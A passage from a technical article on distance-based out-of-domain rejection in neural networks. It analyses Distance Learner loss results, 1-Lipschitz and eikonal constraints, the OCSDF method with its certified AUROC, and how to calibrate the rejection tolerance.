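| Separated spheres | 1 | 500 | 0.10 | 1 million | $3.2\times10^{-7}$ | 0.0006 |
| Separated spheres | 2 | 500 | 0.10 | 1 million | $3.0\times10^{-6}$ | 0.0017 |
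| Swiss rolls | 1 | 2 | 0.40 | 50,000 | $3.9\times10^{-7}$ | 0.0006 |
| Swiss rolls | 1 | 50 | 0.40 | 50,000 | $2.3\times10^{-6}$ | 0.0015 |
| Swiss rolls | 1 | 500 | 0.40 | 1 million | $1.84\times10^{-5}$ | 0.0043 |
| Concentric spheres | 1 | 2 | 0.10 | 1 million | $5.1\times10^{-9}$ | 0.0001 |
| Concentric spheres | 1 | 50 | 0.10 | 1 million | $3.5\times10^{-7}$ | 0.0006 |
| Concentric spheres | 2 | 50 | 0.14 | 2 million | $1.3\times10^{-7}$ | 0.0004 |
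| Concentric spheres | 25 | 500 | 0.14 | 6 million | $2.6\times10^{-6}$ | 0.0016 |
| Concentric spheres | 50 | 500 | 0.14 | 6 million | $1.38\times10^{-5}$ | 0.0037 |

A few of the published figures look odd. The loss table gives $n=1$ for the concentric circles, but a circle needs at least two dimensions, and the list of training settings gives $n=2$. The test losses for separated circles in 50 and 500 dimensions agree to four digits, which may be a copying error. The training losses for these two settings are also four and seven times the test loss, respectively, though training loss would normally be slightly lower.

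The loss generally rises with the input dimension. For Swiss rolls, it is 47 times as high at $n=500$ as at $n=2$, despite 20 times as many off-manifold points. But the rows also differ in band width, number of points and tuning, so they do not isolate the effect of dimension. Concentric spheres in 50 dimensions have a lower loss with $m=2$ than with $m=1$, perhaps because the $m=2$ case has twice as many off-manifold points.

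The last row, with $m=50$ and $n=500$, is the closest to real images. Its root mean squared error is 0.0037, compared with a band width of 0.14, but this average includes the far labels, so the error for a point's own class could be larger. With two classes, the own-class mean squared error is at most twice the loss, or $2.76\times10^{-5}$, which has a root of 0.0053. It would reach that limit if the network got every far label exactly right. With ten classes, the own-class mean squared error could be up to ten times the loss.

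An average can also hide large individual errors. The loss would be the same if one test point in 360 had an own-class distance wrong by 0.1 and every other distance were exact.

In the last row the test loss is 12 times the training loss, probably in part because the network overfits. The mix of points may also contribute. According to the settings that Chetan and Kwatra released with their code, half of the 200,000 test points lie on the spheres, compared with one thirteenth of the training points. If errors are larger on the spheres, this difference would raise the test loss, but by a factor of at most 6.5.

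Because the data are rescaled, errors and distances such as 0.14 could be in the units of the original spheres or of the smaller ones inside the unit hypercube. The band width must refer to the original circles, because otherwise no network could reach a loss of $5\times10^{-9}$. In a unit square, the two concentric circles would be at most 0.12 apart, so bands of 0.10 around each would overlap, and many points in the overlap would have contradictory targets for the same class, such as 0.05 and 1.0.

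The targets, however, were probably rescaled along with the data. Chetan and Kwatra's published command for the 50-dimensional spheres trains on a target named "normed actual distances". If the name is accurate, the errors in the table are in rescaled units and must be multiplied by the rescaling factor to get the errors in the original units. The factor is at least 2.8 for the concentric circles, which are 2.8 across with their bands. Chetan and Kwatra do not give the factor for 500 dimensions.

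The factor matters for judging the last row. A model that always output the average own-class distance in the test set, 0.035, would have a root mean squared error of 0.045, so an error of at most 0.0053 would be very good by comparison. If rescaling had divided all distances by 3, the same model would have an error of only 0.015, and the network's error could be as much as a third of that.

The test points all lie on the manifolds or inside the bands, and were generated in the same way as the training points. Most inputs that the rule should reject lie outside the bands, so low test losses are not evidence that it rejects them. The table also has no entry for the 50-dimensional Swiss rolls, the dataset on which the estimate of the normal directions failed.

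### What the far label does to the learned function

The far label usually differs from the true distance. With two concentric circles, every point on the inner circle is 0.3 from the outer one, but its target is 1.0. With separated circles, the distance from a point on one circle to the other ranges from 0.5 to 2.5, but the target is still 1.0 for every point. The networks learned the 1.0 target. In Chetan and Kwatra's maps of the predicted distance to one class, the predictions are close to 1.0 near the other class's manifold.

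With concentric circles in the plane and bands of 0.10, the targets change with the radius as follows:

| Radius | True distance to inner circle | Target for inner class | True distance to outer circle | Target for outer class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 1.0 |
| 1.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| 1.15 | 0.15 | no training points | 0.15 | no training points |
| 1.20 | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
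| 1.30 | 0.30 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

Between radius 1.10 and radius 1.20, the output for the outer class has to fall from 1.0 to 0.10. That is a drop of 0.9 over a distance of 0.1, or an average slope of 9, whereas the true distance has a slope of 1. In general, if the gap between the manifolds is $g$ and the band width is $w$, the slope between the facing edges of the bands averages

$$\frac{H-w}{g-2w}.$$

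Any function that fits the targets must be at least this steep somewhere between the bands. Widening the bands to 0.14 leaves 0.02 between them, so the output must fall by 0.86 over that distance, and the slope rises to 43. For separated circles with bands of 0.10, the slope at the narrowest point of the gap is only 3.

If the targets were rescaled but the far label stayed at 1.0, the slopes are even higher. Dividing all lengths by 2.8 shrinks the space between the concentric circles' bands from 0.10 to about 0.036. The output then has to fall from 1.0 to 0.036 over a distance of 0.036, a slope of 27 instead of 9.

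The slope of 43 applies if training points fill the bands up to their facing edges. For 50-dimensional spheres in $\mathbb{R}^{500}$ they do not, because random normal steps hardly ever lead towards the other sphere. The output for the outer class can therefore fall gradually across almost the whole gap of 0.3, with an average slope between 3 and 4 in the original unit.

A gentler slope also has a drawback, because it can begin right at the manifold. Suppose the output for the outer class fell in a straight line from 1.0 at the inner sphere to 0 at the outer one. A point 0.10 inside the outer sphere would then get an output of about 0.33. At a tolerance of 0.14, the rule would reject this point, although its true distance is only 0.10. Such an error would barely raise the test loss, because the test set also has almost no points there.

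The far label also helps with rejection. With exact distances, a tolerance of 0.16 accepts the ambiguous point midway between the circles, at radius 1.15. With bands of 0.10 and outputs that change linearly between them, both outputs would be 0.55 there, and the rule would reject the point at any tolerance below 0.55.

A smaller far label would reduce the slope. For concentric circles with bands of 0.10, a far label of 0.20 would make the slope exactly 1, because 0.20 is the true distance from the edge of one band to the other circle. But the right value depends on the gap between the classes, so a single far label cannot suit many classes separated by different distances. The far label must also stay above the tolerance.

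With a far label of 1.0, no 1-Lipschitz function can fit the targets for the concentric circles. This network therefore lacks the safety margin of an exact distance, which keeps a rejected input rejected under small changes. Where the slope is 9, changing the input by a length of 0.01 can lower the output by 0.09.

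## Constraining the gradient so that the output behaves like a distance

A true distance has slope 1 almost everywhere, but the far label pushes a Distance Learner's slope to 9 or more between classes. One remedy is to add a penalty to the training loss wherever the gradient's length differs from 1, but the penalty acts only at the points where training evaluates it. Another is to build the network so that its slope cannot exceed 1 at any input.

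### The eikonal penalty

The penalty is the average violation of the eikonal condition over a set of sampled points:

$$L_{\text{eik}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\bigl(\|\nabla f(x_i)\|-1\bigr)^2.$$

The penalty applies to the gradient with respect to the input, not the network's weights. It needs no distance labels, so it also works at points whose distance is unknown. *1-Lipschitz Neural Distance Fields* (Coiffier and Béthune, 2024) traces the penalty from image generators, where it made training more stable, to networks that represent three-dimensional shapes. Pose-NDF also uses it.

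A penalty of zero guarantees nothing between the sampled points. Suppose the class is the point 0 on a line, and the training points lie at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on. The function

$$f(x)=x+0.1\sin^2(10\pi x)$$

has the right value and slope 1 at every one of them. Between them its slope swings from about −2.1 to 4.1. At $x=0.05$ its value is 0.15, so a tolerance of 0.14 rejects an input that is only 0.05 from the class. In 450 normal directions the gaps between training points are far wider than on a line.

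Coiffier and Béthune used the eikonal penalty to train two standard networks on the distance to the surface of a model hand. Both networks had unstable gradients that were often longer than 1. Coiffier and Béthune point out that training never reaches the exact minimum of the penalty, so the gradient can be longer than 1 however long training lasts.

Penalties on pairs of points do not guarantee a Lipschitz bound either. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) penalises a network when it maps two nearby inputs too far apart. A heavier penalty lowered the share of violating pairs on all three datasets, but some violations remained. The paper therefore calls its robustness empirical and does not treat the target bound as a certificate.

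A function can have slope ±1 almost everywhere without being the distance. *ViscoReg* (Krishnan and Duraiswami, 2025) gives the example of functions on the interval from 0 to 1 that are zero at both ends. The distance to the nearer end is $\min(x,1-x)$, but any zigzag with slopes of ±1 that is zero at both ends also satisfies the eikonal condition. One of these zigzags returns to zero at 0.5, where the true distance is 0.5, so a classifier using it would accept the input 0.5 at any tolerance.

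Networks for shapes usually add a term that discourages near-zero outputs away from the surface, to prevent such extra zeros. *OREN* (2025), a method for mapping a robot's surroundings, adds a different term. It notes that the eikonal penalty controls the gradient's length but does not supervise its direction or the output values far from any surface.

Krishnan and Duraiswami also report that training on the penalty is unstable. They add a smoothing term that fades during training, and prove a bound on the error of the learned distance. The bound applies to shapes in three dimensions and requires enough samples for their average to approximate the average over the whole region.

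The penalty also makes it harder for a smooth network to fit the true distance near the medial axis. On the interval above, the slope of the true distance jumps from 1 to −1 at 0.5. A smooth network's slope has to pass through 0 there, which increases the penalty. *Medial Axis Aware Learning of Signed Distance Functions* (2026) introduces a second function that drops to zero around the places where the gradient jumps, with a loss term that measures the size of that set.

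### Networks that are 1-Lipschitz by construction

If one layer stretches distances by at most a factor of 2 and the next by at most a factor of 3, the two together stretch them by at most a factor of 6. A network whose layers all have a factor of at most 1 is therefore 1-Lipschitz, whatever its training data. For a layer that computes $Wx+b$, the factor is the spectral norm of $W$ (its largest singular value), and for a ReLU it is at most 1.

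*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on such networks, compares several ways to control the spectral norm. A penalty can pull each $W$ towards an orthogonal matrix, which preserves all lengths, but again $W$ ends up only approximately orthogonal. The stricter method trains an unconstrained matrix $\theta$ and computes $W=\Phi(\theta)$, where $\Phi$ returns only matrices of spectral norm at most 1, so every $\theta$ gives a valid layer. After training, $W$ can usually be computed once and stored.

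Keeping the slope close to 1 is harder than keeping it at or below 1. The simplest distance field is $|t|$, the distance to the point 0 on a line. A small network can compute it by mapping $t$ to the pair $(t,-t)/\sqrt2$, applying a suitable activation function, and combining the two results with a weight vector of length 1. ReLU sets the negative entry to zero, so the best such combination is $|t|/2$, whose slope has magnitude of only one half.

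The GroupSort activation avoids this loss because it sorts the entries instead of setting negative ones to zero. It turns the pair into $(|t|,-|t|)/\sqrt2$, and the weights $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ then give exactly $|t|$. Brau and colleagues cite proofs that GroupSort networks can approximate any real-valued 1-Lipschitz function. ReLU networks can too if each layer adds its result to its input. In principle, then, both architectures can approximate a distance field.

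An ordinary network can also be made 1-Lipschitz after training by dividing its outputs by its Lipschitz constant $L$. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, observe that this changes none of its classifications. However, the divided outputs no longer measure distance correctly. If a Distance Learner has a slope of 9 somewhere, $L$ is at least 9. Its outputs are below 1, so the division brings them below 0.112, and a tolerance of 0.14 would reject nothing.

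The guarantee also depends on correct arithmetic. The power method, a common algorithm for computing the spectral norm, approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early leaves the layer slightly steeper than it should be. Brau and colleagues describe a case in which a flawed certifier classified 98.42% of MNIST test images as robust, although an attack succeeded on more than the remaining 1.58%.

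### Why rejections are sound and acceptances may be wrong

From here on, $f$ is at most 0 on the class manifold and positive far from it. If $f$ is also 1-Lipschitz and $p$ is the point of $M$ nearest to $x$, then

$$f(x)\le f(p)+\|x-p\|\le d(x,M).$$

If $f$ is 0 on the class manifold and its gradient norm is at most 1 everywhere, $f(x)$ never exceeds the true distance from $x$ to the manifold. Any input rejected because $f(x)$ exceeds the tolerance is therefore farther from the manifold than the tolerance allows. However, $f$ can underestimate the distance. For example, a function that is 0 everywhere meets both conditions and accepts every input.

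The same argument applies to several classes, each with its own output $f_c$. If the smallest output exceeds the tolerance, then $x$ is further than the tolerance from every class manifold. However, the class with the smallest output is not guaranteed to be the nearest, because the outputs may underestimate some distances more than others.

The condition that $f$ is at most 0 on all of $M$ is hard to check, since training sees only examples. If $f$ is at most 0 at every training example $x_i$, the same inequality gives

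$$f(x)\le\min_i\|x-x_i\|.$$

So the network rejects only inputs that a nearest-neighbour rule with the same tolerance would also reject. This leniency is essential for the 50-dimensional sphere, where examples are so sparse that a nearest-neighbour rule with a tolerance of 0.14 would reject nearly all new points. A 1-Lipschitz network can accept these points if its output stays low between the examples, but the constraint doesn't guarantee this, so the network may reject points that lie exactly on the sphere.

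Soundness here concerns Euclidean distance only, so the network can still reject an oddly lit cat without breaking the guarantee.

### The hinge Kantorovich–Rubinstein loss

Béthune, Novello and colleagues (2023), in *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, train a network to output a distance without distance labels. Their method, One Class Signed Distance Function (OCSDF), needs examples of one class and *negative examples*, which are points outside the class at unknown distances.

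A *signed distance* is the distance to a region's boundary, with opposite signs on the two sides. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) includes a short proof that the signed distance remains 1-Lipschitz when a step crosses the boundary. Béthune and colleagues make it positive inside the class, so their score is $-f$ in the convention used here. A thin manifold has no inside, so its signed distance in their convention is $-d(x,M)$.

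With $y=-1$ for examples of the class and $y=+1$ for negative examples, the loss at one point is

$$\ell(x,y)=-y\,f(x)+\lambda\max\bigl(0,\;m-y\,f(x)\bigr).$$

Minimizing the Kantorovich–Rubinstein term $-yf(x)$ pushes outputs down on the class and up on the negative examples. Without a limit on the slope, a network could lower the term indefinitely by scaling up its outputs. A 1-Lipschitz network's outputs at two points can differ by at most the distance between them, so minimizing the term pushes the slope up towards 1.

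The hinge term, with weight $\lambda$, penalizes every class example whose output is above $-m$ and every negative example whose output is below $m$, where $m>0$ is the *margin*. This fixes where the output crosses zero. The Kantorovich–Rubinstein term cannot do this, because adding a constant to $f$ raises the average on both groups equally. Béthune and colleagues also prove in *Pay attention to your loss* that this term alone can produce a classifier whose error is close to 50%, even when the classes don't overlap and the best possible constant is added to $f$.

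For example, suppose the class is the point 0 on a line and $f(x)=|x|-c$. The Kantorovich–Rubinstein term is the same for every $c$. If the nearest negative examples are at distance 1 and the margin is 0.1, the hinge term is zero for every $c$ between 0.1 and 0.9. The loss is therefore equal for all these values, so the zero crossing could lie almost anywhere in the gap.

The theorem of Béthune and colleagues therefore requires negative examples that fill the whole space, apart from a gap of $2m$ around the class. They call this a *complementary distribution*. In the example, the nearest negative examples would be at distance 0.2, and only $c=0.1$ would avoid the hinge penalty. In general, the minimiser over all 1-Lipschitz functions satisfies

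$$f(x)=d(x,M)-m$$

on the class manifold and on the region of the negative examples. The output is $-m$ on the manifold, 0 at distance $m$ and $m$ at distance $2m$. Adding $m$ recovers the exact distance.

The proof has three steps:

1. The hinge term is zero, so $f\le-m$ on the class and $f\ge m$ on the negative examples.
2. Every point of a thin manifold has negative examples $2m$ away. A 1-Lipschitz function can fall by only $2m$ over that length, so it is exactly $-m$ on the manifold. It can then be at most $d(x,M)-m$ elsewhere.
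3. The Kantorovich–Rubinstein term rewards high outputs on the negative examples, so the minimiser reaches this limit.

Béthune and colleagues state the theorem for every $\lambda>0$, but the first step fails for some distributions. Suppose a class consists of two points on a line, at 0 and 10, with nine tenths of its examples at 0. The negative examples are spread evenly from −5 to 15, outside the gaps, so half of them are nearest to each point. Lowering $f$ by $s$ around 0 reduces the loss on the class examples by $0.9s$ and raises it on the negative ones by only $0.5s$. The hinge term also penalizes the lower output on the few negative examples just outside the gap. With $m=0.05$ and $\lambda=100$, the total loss is lowest at $s\approx0.04$, so the output around 0 is about 0.04 too low.

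This error shrinks in proportion to $1/\lambda$. Coiffier and Béthune correct the statement by making zero hinge loss a condition of their own theorem, and conclude that $\lambda$ should be large in practice. The error also grows when negative examples near the class are scarce, as they are in high dimensions.

### Moving negative examples towards the boundary

OCSDF starts from uniform random points in a box $B$, which for images contains every possible setting of the pixels. Such points almost never fall on a thin manifold, so they are safe to use as negative examples, but they are very far from it. With MNIST pixels scaled from −1 to 1, a uniform random image is about 32 from a completely black one, while the margin is only 0.79.

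OCSDF therefore moves the random points towards the surface where the current network outputs $m$. This is a version of the Newton–Raphson method, which finds where a function takes a given value by following its slope. The procedure for one negative example is:

1. Draw a starting point $z$ uniformly from $B$ and a number $\eta$ uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. Update the point $T$ times with

$$z\leftarrow z-\frac{\eta}{T}\,\bigl(f(z)-m\bigr)\,\frac{\nabla f(z)}{\|\nabla f(z)\|^2}.$$

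3. After each update, move any coordinate that has left $B$ back to its edge.

If $\eta=T=1$ and $f$ is linear, a single update lands exactly on the target surface. The random $\eta$ instead spreads the examples along the path. Dividing by the squared length of the gradient compensates when the network's slope is below 1.

Training alternates between making negative examples and updating the network on them. The first few epochs use only uniform random points. In the theoretical version, the network trains to convergence before each new set of negative examples. The experimental version makes only a few weight updates per set, which is much faster but can oscillate and loses some of the guarantees.

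The formula also keeps the examples further from the class than its purpose suggests. If $f$ is close to linear along the path, each update shortens the remaining gap by a factor of $1-\eta/T$. With the 16 steps used on MNIST, even $\eta=1$ leaves $(15/16)^{16}\approx36\%$ of the original gap. The negative examples would then cover the outer part of the path well but hardly cover the region next to the class. More steps do not help, because the remaining fraction tends to $1/e\approx37\%$.

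Unlike the Distance Learner, OCSDF needs no tangent directions, manifold dimension or far label to make its training points. An example of another class can serve as a negative example, and the output there only has to be above the margin. For the two concentric spheres, an ideal OCSDF output for the outer class would be $0.3-m$ on the inner sphere instead of 1.0, with slope 1 between the spheres. The margin $m$ would have to be at most 0.15, half the gap between the spheres.

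### Results on tables and images

On two-dimensional toy data, Béthune and colleagues compared OCSDF, which uses a 1-Lipschitz network, with an ordinary network trained to separate the class from the same kind of negative examples. After 10,000 training steps, the ordinary network's steepest slope at a training point was between 27 and 1,421, depending on the dataset. Its outputs soon exceeded 1,000, while OCSDF's stayed close to the signed distance.

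OCSDF was then tested for anomaly detection on 19 tabular datasets with between 3 and 400 columns. The training data included the anomalies, without labels. OCSDF's average rank by AUROC was 7.1 among 15 methods. Isolation forests, which score a data point by how few random splits separate it from the rest, had the best average rank, 4.5. Nearest-neighbour distance averaged 7.8. Deep SVDD, which trains a network to map the normal class close to a single point and scores inputs by their distance from that point, averaged 11.2.

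The rank of 7.1 somewhat overstates the method's performance, because Béthune and colleagues tried four margins on each dataset and reported the best average. Results also varied greatly, with an AUROC of 95.0% on a heart-monitoring dataset but a below-chance 46.0% on a speech dataset with 400 columns. On a dataset of network connections, the AUROC was 67.5%, with a standard deviation of 37 points between runs.

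OCSDF and the nearest-neighbour method both score inputs by Euclidean distance, but their results often differed. On a wine dataset, OCSDF reached 81.5% and nearest neighbours reached 45.0%. On a breast cancer dataset, OCSDF reached 82.6% and nearest neighbours reached 97.0%.

The image experiments used a separate network for each class of MNIST and CIFAR-10, trained on that class. Each network was tested on separating 1,000 test images of its class from 9,000 of the other nine. The table gives the mean AUROC over the ten classes.

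| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| OCSDF | 95.5% | 57.4% |
| Deep SVDD | 94.8% | 64.8% |
| One-class support vector machine | 91.3% | 64.8% |
| Isolation forest | 92.3% | 55.4% |

On MNIST, OCSDF's scores ranged from 89.4% for the digit 8 to 99.8% for 1. On CIFAR-10 it did best on ships (68.6%) and aeroplanes (68.2%), and fell just below chance on deer and horses. Choosing a separate margin for each class raised the CIFAR-10 mean to 62.1%. Béthune and colleagues leave that figure out of their main comparison because choosing the margins requires knowledge of the other classes.

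OCSDF did even worse on larger photographs, barely exceeding 55% when trained on cats and tested against dogs. Béthune and colleagues conclude that the signed distance suits tabular data and simple images but does not generalise meaningfully to higher dimensions. They attribute this to Euclidean distance between pixels being a poor measure of how different two images are.

That is probably only part of the explanation. The paper also reports that the average length of the network's gradient on images rarely exceeds 0.3, because length-preserving layers for images are hard to build. The network therefore did not learn the Euclidean distance. A one-class support vector machine, which usually does rely on Euclidean distances between inputs, scored seven points higher on CIFAR-10. Exact nearest-neighbour distances on the same images would have distinguished between the two explanations, but the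 image experiments do not include them.

A low slope also weakens the rejection rule. If the output is only 0.3 times the true distance, a tolerance of 0.14 accepts inputs up to about 0.47 from the class. The one-sided guarantee does not rule out these wrong acceptances.

Béthune and colleagues generated images by starting from noise and running 64 steps of the Newton–Raphson procedure towards the average output of the class. Many of the images looked like the right digit, but some looked like other digits, which the network had not been trained on. The network can therefore give those digits a typical score for its own class.

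### Certified AUROC

An attacker who changes both in-domain and out-of-domain inputs by a length of at most $\epsilon$ can raise a 1-Lipschitz network's score for one and lower its score for the other by at most $\epsilon$ each, which closes a gap of up to $2\epsilon$. The AUROC under any such attack is therefore at least

$$P\bigl(f(x_{\text{out}})-f(x_{\text{in}})>2\epsilon\bigr),$$

where $x_{\text{out}}$ and $x_{\text{in}}$ are a random out-of-domain and a random in-domain input. Béthune and colleagues call this lower bound the *certified AUROC*. It needs only the ordinary scores, so nobody has to run an attack to compute it.

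They also measured the AUROC under an actual attack, projected gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the input in the direction that most worsens the score. The certified values in the table are averages over several runs, but the attacked OCSDF values come from a single run. Attack radii are Euclidean lengths.

| Attack radius | MNIST: OCSDF certified | MNIST: OCSDF attacked | MNIST: Deep SVDD attacked | CIFAR-10: OCSDF certified | CIFAR-10: OCSDF attacked | CIFAR-10: Deep SVDD attacked |
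|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 93.2% | 93.2% | 90.2% | 53.1% | 59.0% | 54.4% |
| 16/255 | 89.9% | 92.8% | 89.7% | 48.8% | 58.2% | 46.5% |
| 36/255 | 78.4% | 91.8% | 88.2% | 38.4% | 56.7% | 28.4% |
| 72/255 | 57.5% | 89.8% | 84.5% | 22.5% | 53.9% | 9.2% |
| 144/255 | – | 83.1% | 74.1% | – | 48.4% | 0.7% |
| 255/255 | – | 68.2% | 61.9% | – | 39.8% | 0.1% |

On CIFAR-10 at radius 72/255, the attack reduced Deep SVDD to 9.2% but left OCSDF at 53.9%. OCSDF was barely better than chance before the attack, so its score had little room to fall. The MNIST comparison is more informative because both methods work well there without an attack. OCSDF stayed ahead at every radius, but by only about 3 to 9 points.

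The certified values fall much faster than the attacked ones because the certificate must allow for a slope of 1, while the output of a network with slope 0.3 changes by only about 0.3 times the length of the attack. On CIFAR-10, the certified AUROC drops from 57.4% without an attack to 22.5% at radius 72/255, so about three fifths of the correctly ordered pairs have scores less than 0.57 apart.

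### Distance fields for shapes, and several classes

Coiffier and Béthune applied the same loss to curves and surfaces in two and three dimensions, where they could compare the output with the true distance. Their network has 20 layers of 128 neurons, and each layer adds its result to its input. As here, the output is positive outside the shape.

For a closed surface, they label random points as inside or outside. Their theorem leaves a gap of width $m$ on each side of the surface, instead of a gap of $2m$ on one side. The minimiser then equals the signed distance outside the gap, and the error inside the gap is at most $2m$. A curve or an open sheet, the case closest to a class manifold, has no inside, so they use points on the shape itself as the class and uniform random points as negative examples. They found the Newton–Raphson steps unnecessary, as one might expect in two or three dimensions,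 where random points fall near the shape.

The margin $m$ sets the thickness of the learned shape. A large margin leads to consistent underestimates of the distance, and a very small one makes training unstable. For shapes scaled to fit in a box of side 1, a margin of about 0.01 worked well. The capacity a network needs reportedly grows like $(1/m)^n$ in $n$ dimensions, so halving the margin would multiply it by 8 in three dimensions, but by more than $10^{150}$ in 500.

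One experiment tested the one-sided guarantee by comparing the outputs of several networks with the true distance at 100,000 random points, up to 30 units from the centre of a small object. Only the 1-Lipschitz network underestimated the distance at every point. The underestimate is larger near the medial axis, where the gradient of the true distance jumps. A smooth function cannot reproduce that jump, so the network's gradient shrinks there.

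The 1-Lipschitz network reproduced the surface more accurately when trained by ordinary regression on known distances than with the hinge Kantorovich–Rubinstein loss, because the distances carry more information than the labels "inside" and "outside". This suggests training a 1-Lipschitz network on the Distance Learner's off-manifold points. The far label would have to be dropped, because fitting it requires a steeper slope than the network allows. Regression alone also does nothing to keep the output rising outside the band, so the Kantorovich–Rubinstein term might still be useful there.

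Béthune and colleagues never combined their ten one-class networks into a single classifier with a reject option. *Robust-by-Design Classification via Unitary-Gradient Neural Networks* (Brau, Rossolini and colleagues, 2023) defines a multi-class signed distance classifier, in which the difference between any two outputs, $f_i-f_j$, is the signed distance to the boundary between classes $i$ and $j$. The gap between the two highest outputs is then the length of the shortest change to the input that alters the prediction. Only linear functions (plus a constant) can have a gradient of length 1 everywhere, so their network meets this condition almost everywhere, except at corners, where the gradient is undefined.

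Signed distance to the boundary between classes cannot detect out-of-domain inputs. In the example of the two concentric circles, a point in the same plane at radius 10 is 8.7 from the nearest point of the outer class. But it is 8.85 from the boundary, so a signed distance classifier assigns it to the outer class with a very large margin.

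## Setting the tolerance threshold

A Distance Learner accepts an input if its smallest output is at most the tolerance $tol$. Raising the tolerance lowers the *false rejection rate*, the share of valid (in-domain) inputs that the rule rejects. It also raises the *false acceptance rate*, the share of out-of-domain inputs that the rule accepts.

A simulation in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (2024) uses normally distributed scores, with a mean of 5.5 for valid inputs, a mean of −6 for out-of-domain inputs, and a standard deviation of 4 for both. A threshold that accepts 95% of the valid inputs also accepts about 11% of the out-of-domain ones. Reducing that 11% to 5% would mean rejecting 11% of the valid inputs.

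Chetan and Kwatra suggest using domain knowledge or a validation set to choose the tolerance. They also advise making the band width larger than the tolerance, so that the network learns accurate distances throughout the accepted region. However, their own test on concentric spheres uses 0.14 for both, so the off-manifold training points stop exactly at the edge of the accepted region and the network has no training examples just outside it.

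### Limits from the class gap and from noise

If a point is within $tol$ of two class manifolds, the manifolds are at most $2\,tol$ apart. The accepted regions of two classes therefore do not overlap when the tolerance is less than half the gap between their manifolds. Half the gap is 0.15 for the concentric spheres and 0.25 for the separated spheres.

A tolerance of 0.14 is just below 0.15, the value above which the accepted regions overlap, so the unit of length matters. The name of the training target suggests that the network's outputs are in rescaled units. If they are, the tolerance in the original units is 0.14 times the rescaling factor, and any factor above 1.07 would make the regions overlap.

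Noise in valid inputs sets a lower limit on the tolerance. Independent noise with standard deviation $s$ in every coordinate moves a point about $s\sqrt{n-m}$ off its manifold, where $n-m$ is the manifold's codimension. This distance has a standard deviation of only about $0.7s$. The table applies these estimates to the 50-dimensional spheres in $\mathbb{R}^{500}$ (codimension 450) and assumes exact distances.

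| Noise $s$ | Typical distance | Valid inputs accepted at $tol=0.14$ | Tolerance that accepts 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.106 | almost 100% | 0.112 |
| 0.006 | 0.127 | 99.9% | 0.134 |
| 0.0065 | 0.138 | 68% | 0.145 |
| 0.007 | 0.148 | 4% | 0.157 |
| 0.01 | 0.212 | almost 0% | 0.224 |

Because the distances vary so little, a small increase in noise turns nearly all acceptances into rejections. Once $s$ exceeds about 0.0067, no tolerance both accepts 95% of the noisy inputs and keeps the accepted regions apart.

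In that case, it may be better to let the regions overlap. With $s=0.01$, a noisy point from the inner sphere is about 0.212 from that sphere and $\sqrt{0.3^2+0.212^2}\approx0.367$ from the outer one, because random noise hardly moves it towards the other class. With a tolerance of 0.224, the model would accept most such points and still classify them correctly. It would also accept points midway between the spheres, but an extra rule could reject any input within the tolerance of both classes. The band width would also have to grow beyond 0.224.

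The tolerance also depends on image size, so a tolerance chosen at one resolution will not work at another. Noise of 0.01 per pixel moves a 784-pixel image of a handwritten 1 by about 0.28, but moves a 224 × 224 colour image by about 3.9.

### The 95% rule

In practice, nobody knows the noise and the codimension this precisely. The usual method, which needs no out-of-domain examples, is to take valid examples that the network has not trained on, compute the smallest output for each, and set the tolerance so that 95% of them pass.

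Researchers then report the false acceptance rate at this threshold, usually called FPR95, for "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate", with in-domain inputs as the positives. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured it in *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* for several scores based on distances between a network's internal features. With nearest-neighbour distance, a network trained on the thousand classes of ImageNet-1k accepted 38.88% of out-of-domain images on average, and one trained on CIFAR-10 accepted 10.68%. Their method pulls extreme training features towards the average. It improved NNGuide, a score that combines nearest-neighbour distance with the classifier's outputs, by lowering the rate from 27.88% to 25.29% for ImageNet-1k and from 9.63% to 8.72% for CIFAR-10.

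A good AUROC does not guarantee a low false acceptance rate at the chosen threshold. Liu and colleagues report that a score called ViM had nearly the same AUROC on pictures of textures for the ImageNet-1k network (94.37%) and the CIFAR-10 network (94.41%), but its false acceptance rate was 15.73% for the first and 39.84% for the second.

The proportion of out-of-domain inputs also matters. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are out-of-domain. At the ImageNet-1k rate for nearest-neighbour distance, the rule rejects about 61 of them, but it also rejects 495 valid inputs. Only 11% of the rejected inputs are out-of-domain.

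A validation set that includes out-of-domain examples would make it possible to trade off false acceptances against false rejections directly, but the result depends on the examples. For the ImageNet-1k network with nearest-neighbour distance, the false acceptance rate was 15.57% on textures and 60.71% on photographs of places. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023) notes that any practical system must use one threshold for all kinds of out-of-domain input, but does not settle how to choose it without knowing what those inputs will be.

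*Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) suggests using misclassified validation examples as a stand-in for out-of-domain inputs. In all its tests, the resulting threshold was stricter than the best threshold for real out-of-domain data. The method cannot be used on Chetan and Kwatra's datasets, because their network classified every test point correctly.

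### Conformal calibration

The plain 95% rule is unreliable with few examples. With 20 valid examples, it sets the tolerance at the 19th smallest score. A new valid input is equally likely to take any of the 21 positions in the combined ranking, so its score exceeds the tolerance with probability 2/21, or 9.5%.

Conformal calibration corrects for this. Let $S_1,\dots,S_N$ be the smallest outputs for $N$ held-out valid examples, and let $\alpha$ be the false rejection rate that one is willing to accept. The tolerance is the $r$-th smallest score, where

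$$r=\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil.$$

The brackets mean rounding up. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), which uses this rule to detect adversarial inputs, sets the threshold to infinity if $r>N$, so the detector rejects nothing. A 5% target therefore needs at least 19 calibration examples, and a 1% target needs at least 99.

With 999 examples and a target of 5%, $r=1000\times0.95=950$, so the tolerance is the 950th smallest score. A new valid input's score exceeds it only if it is among the 50 highest of all 1,000 scores, which has a probability of 5%.

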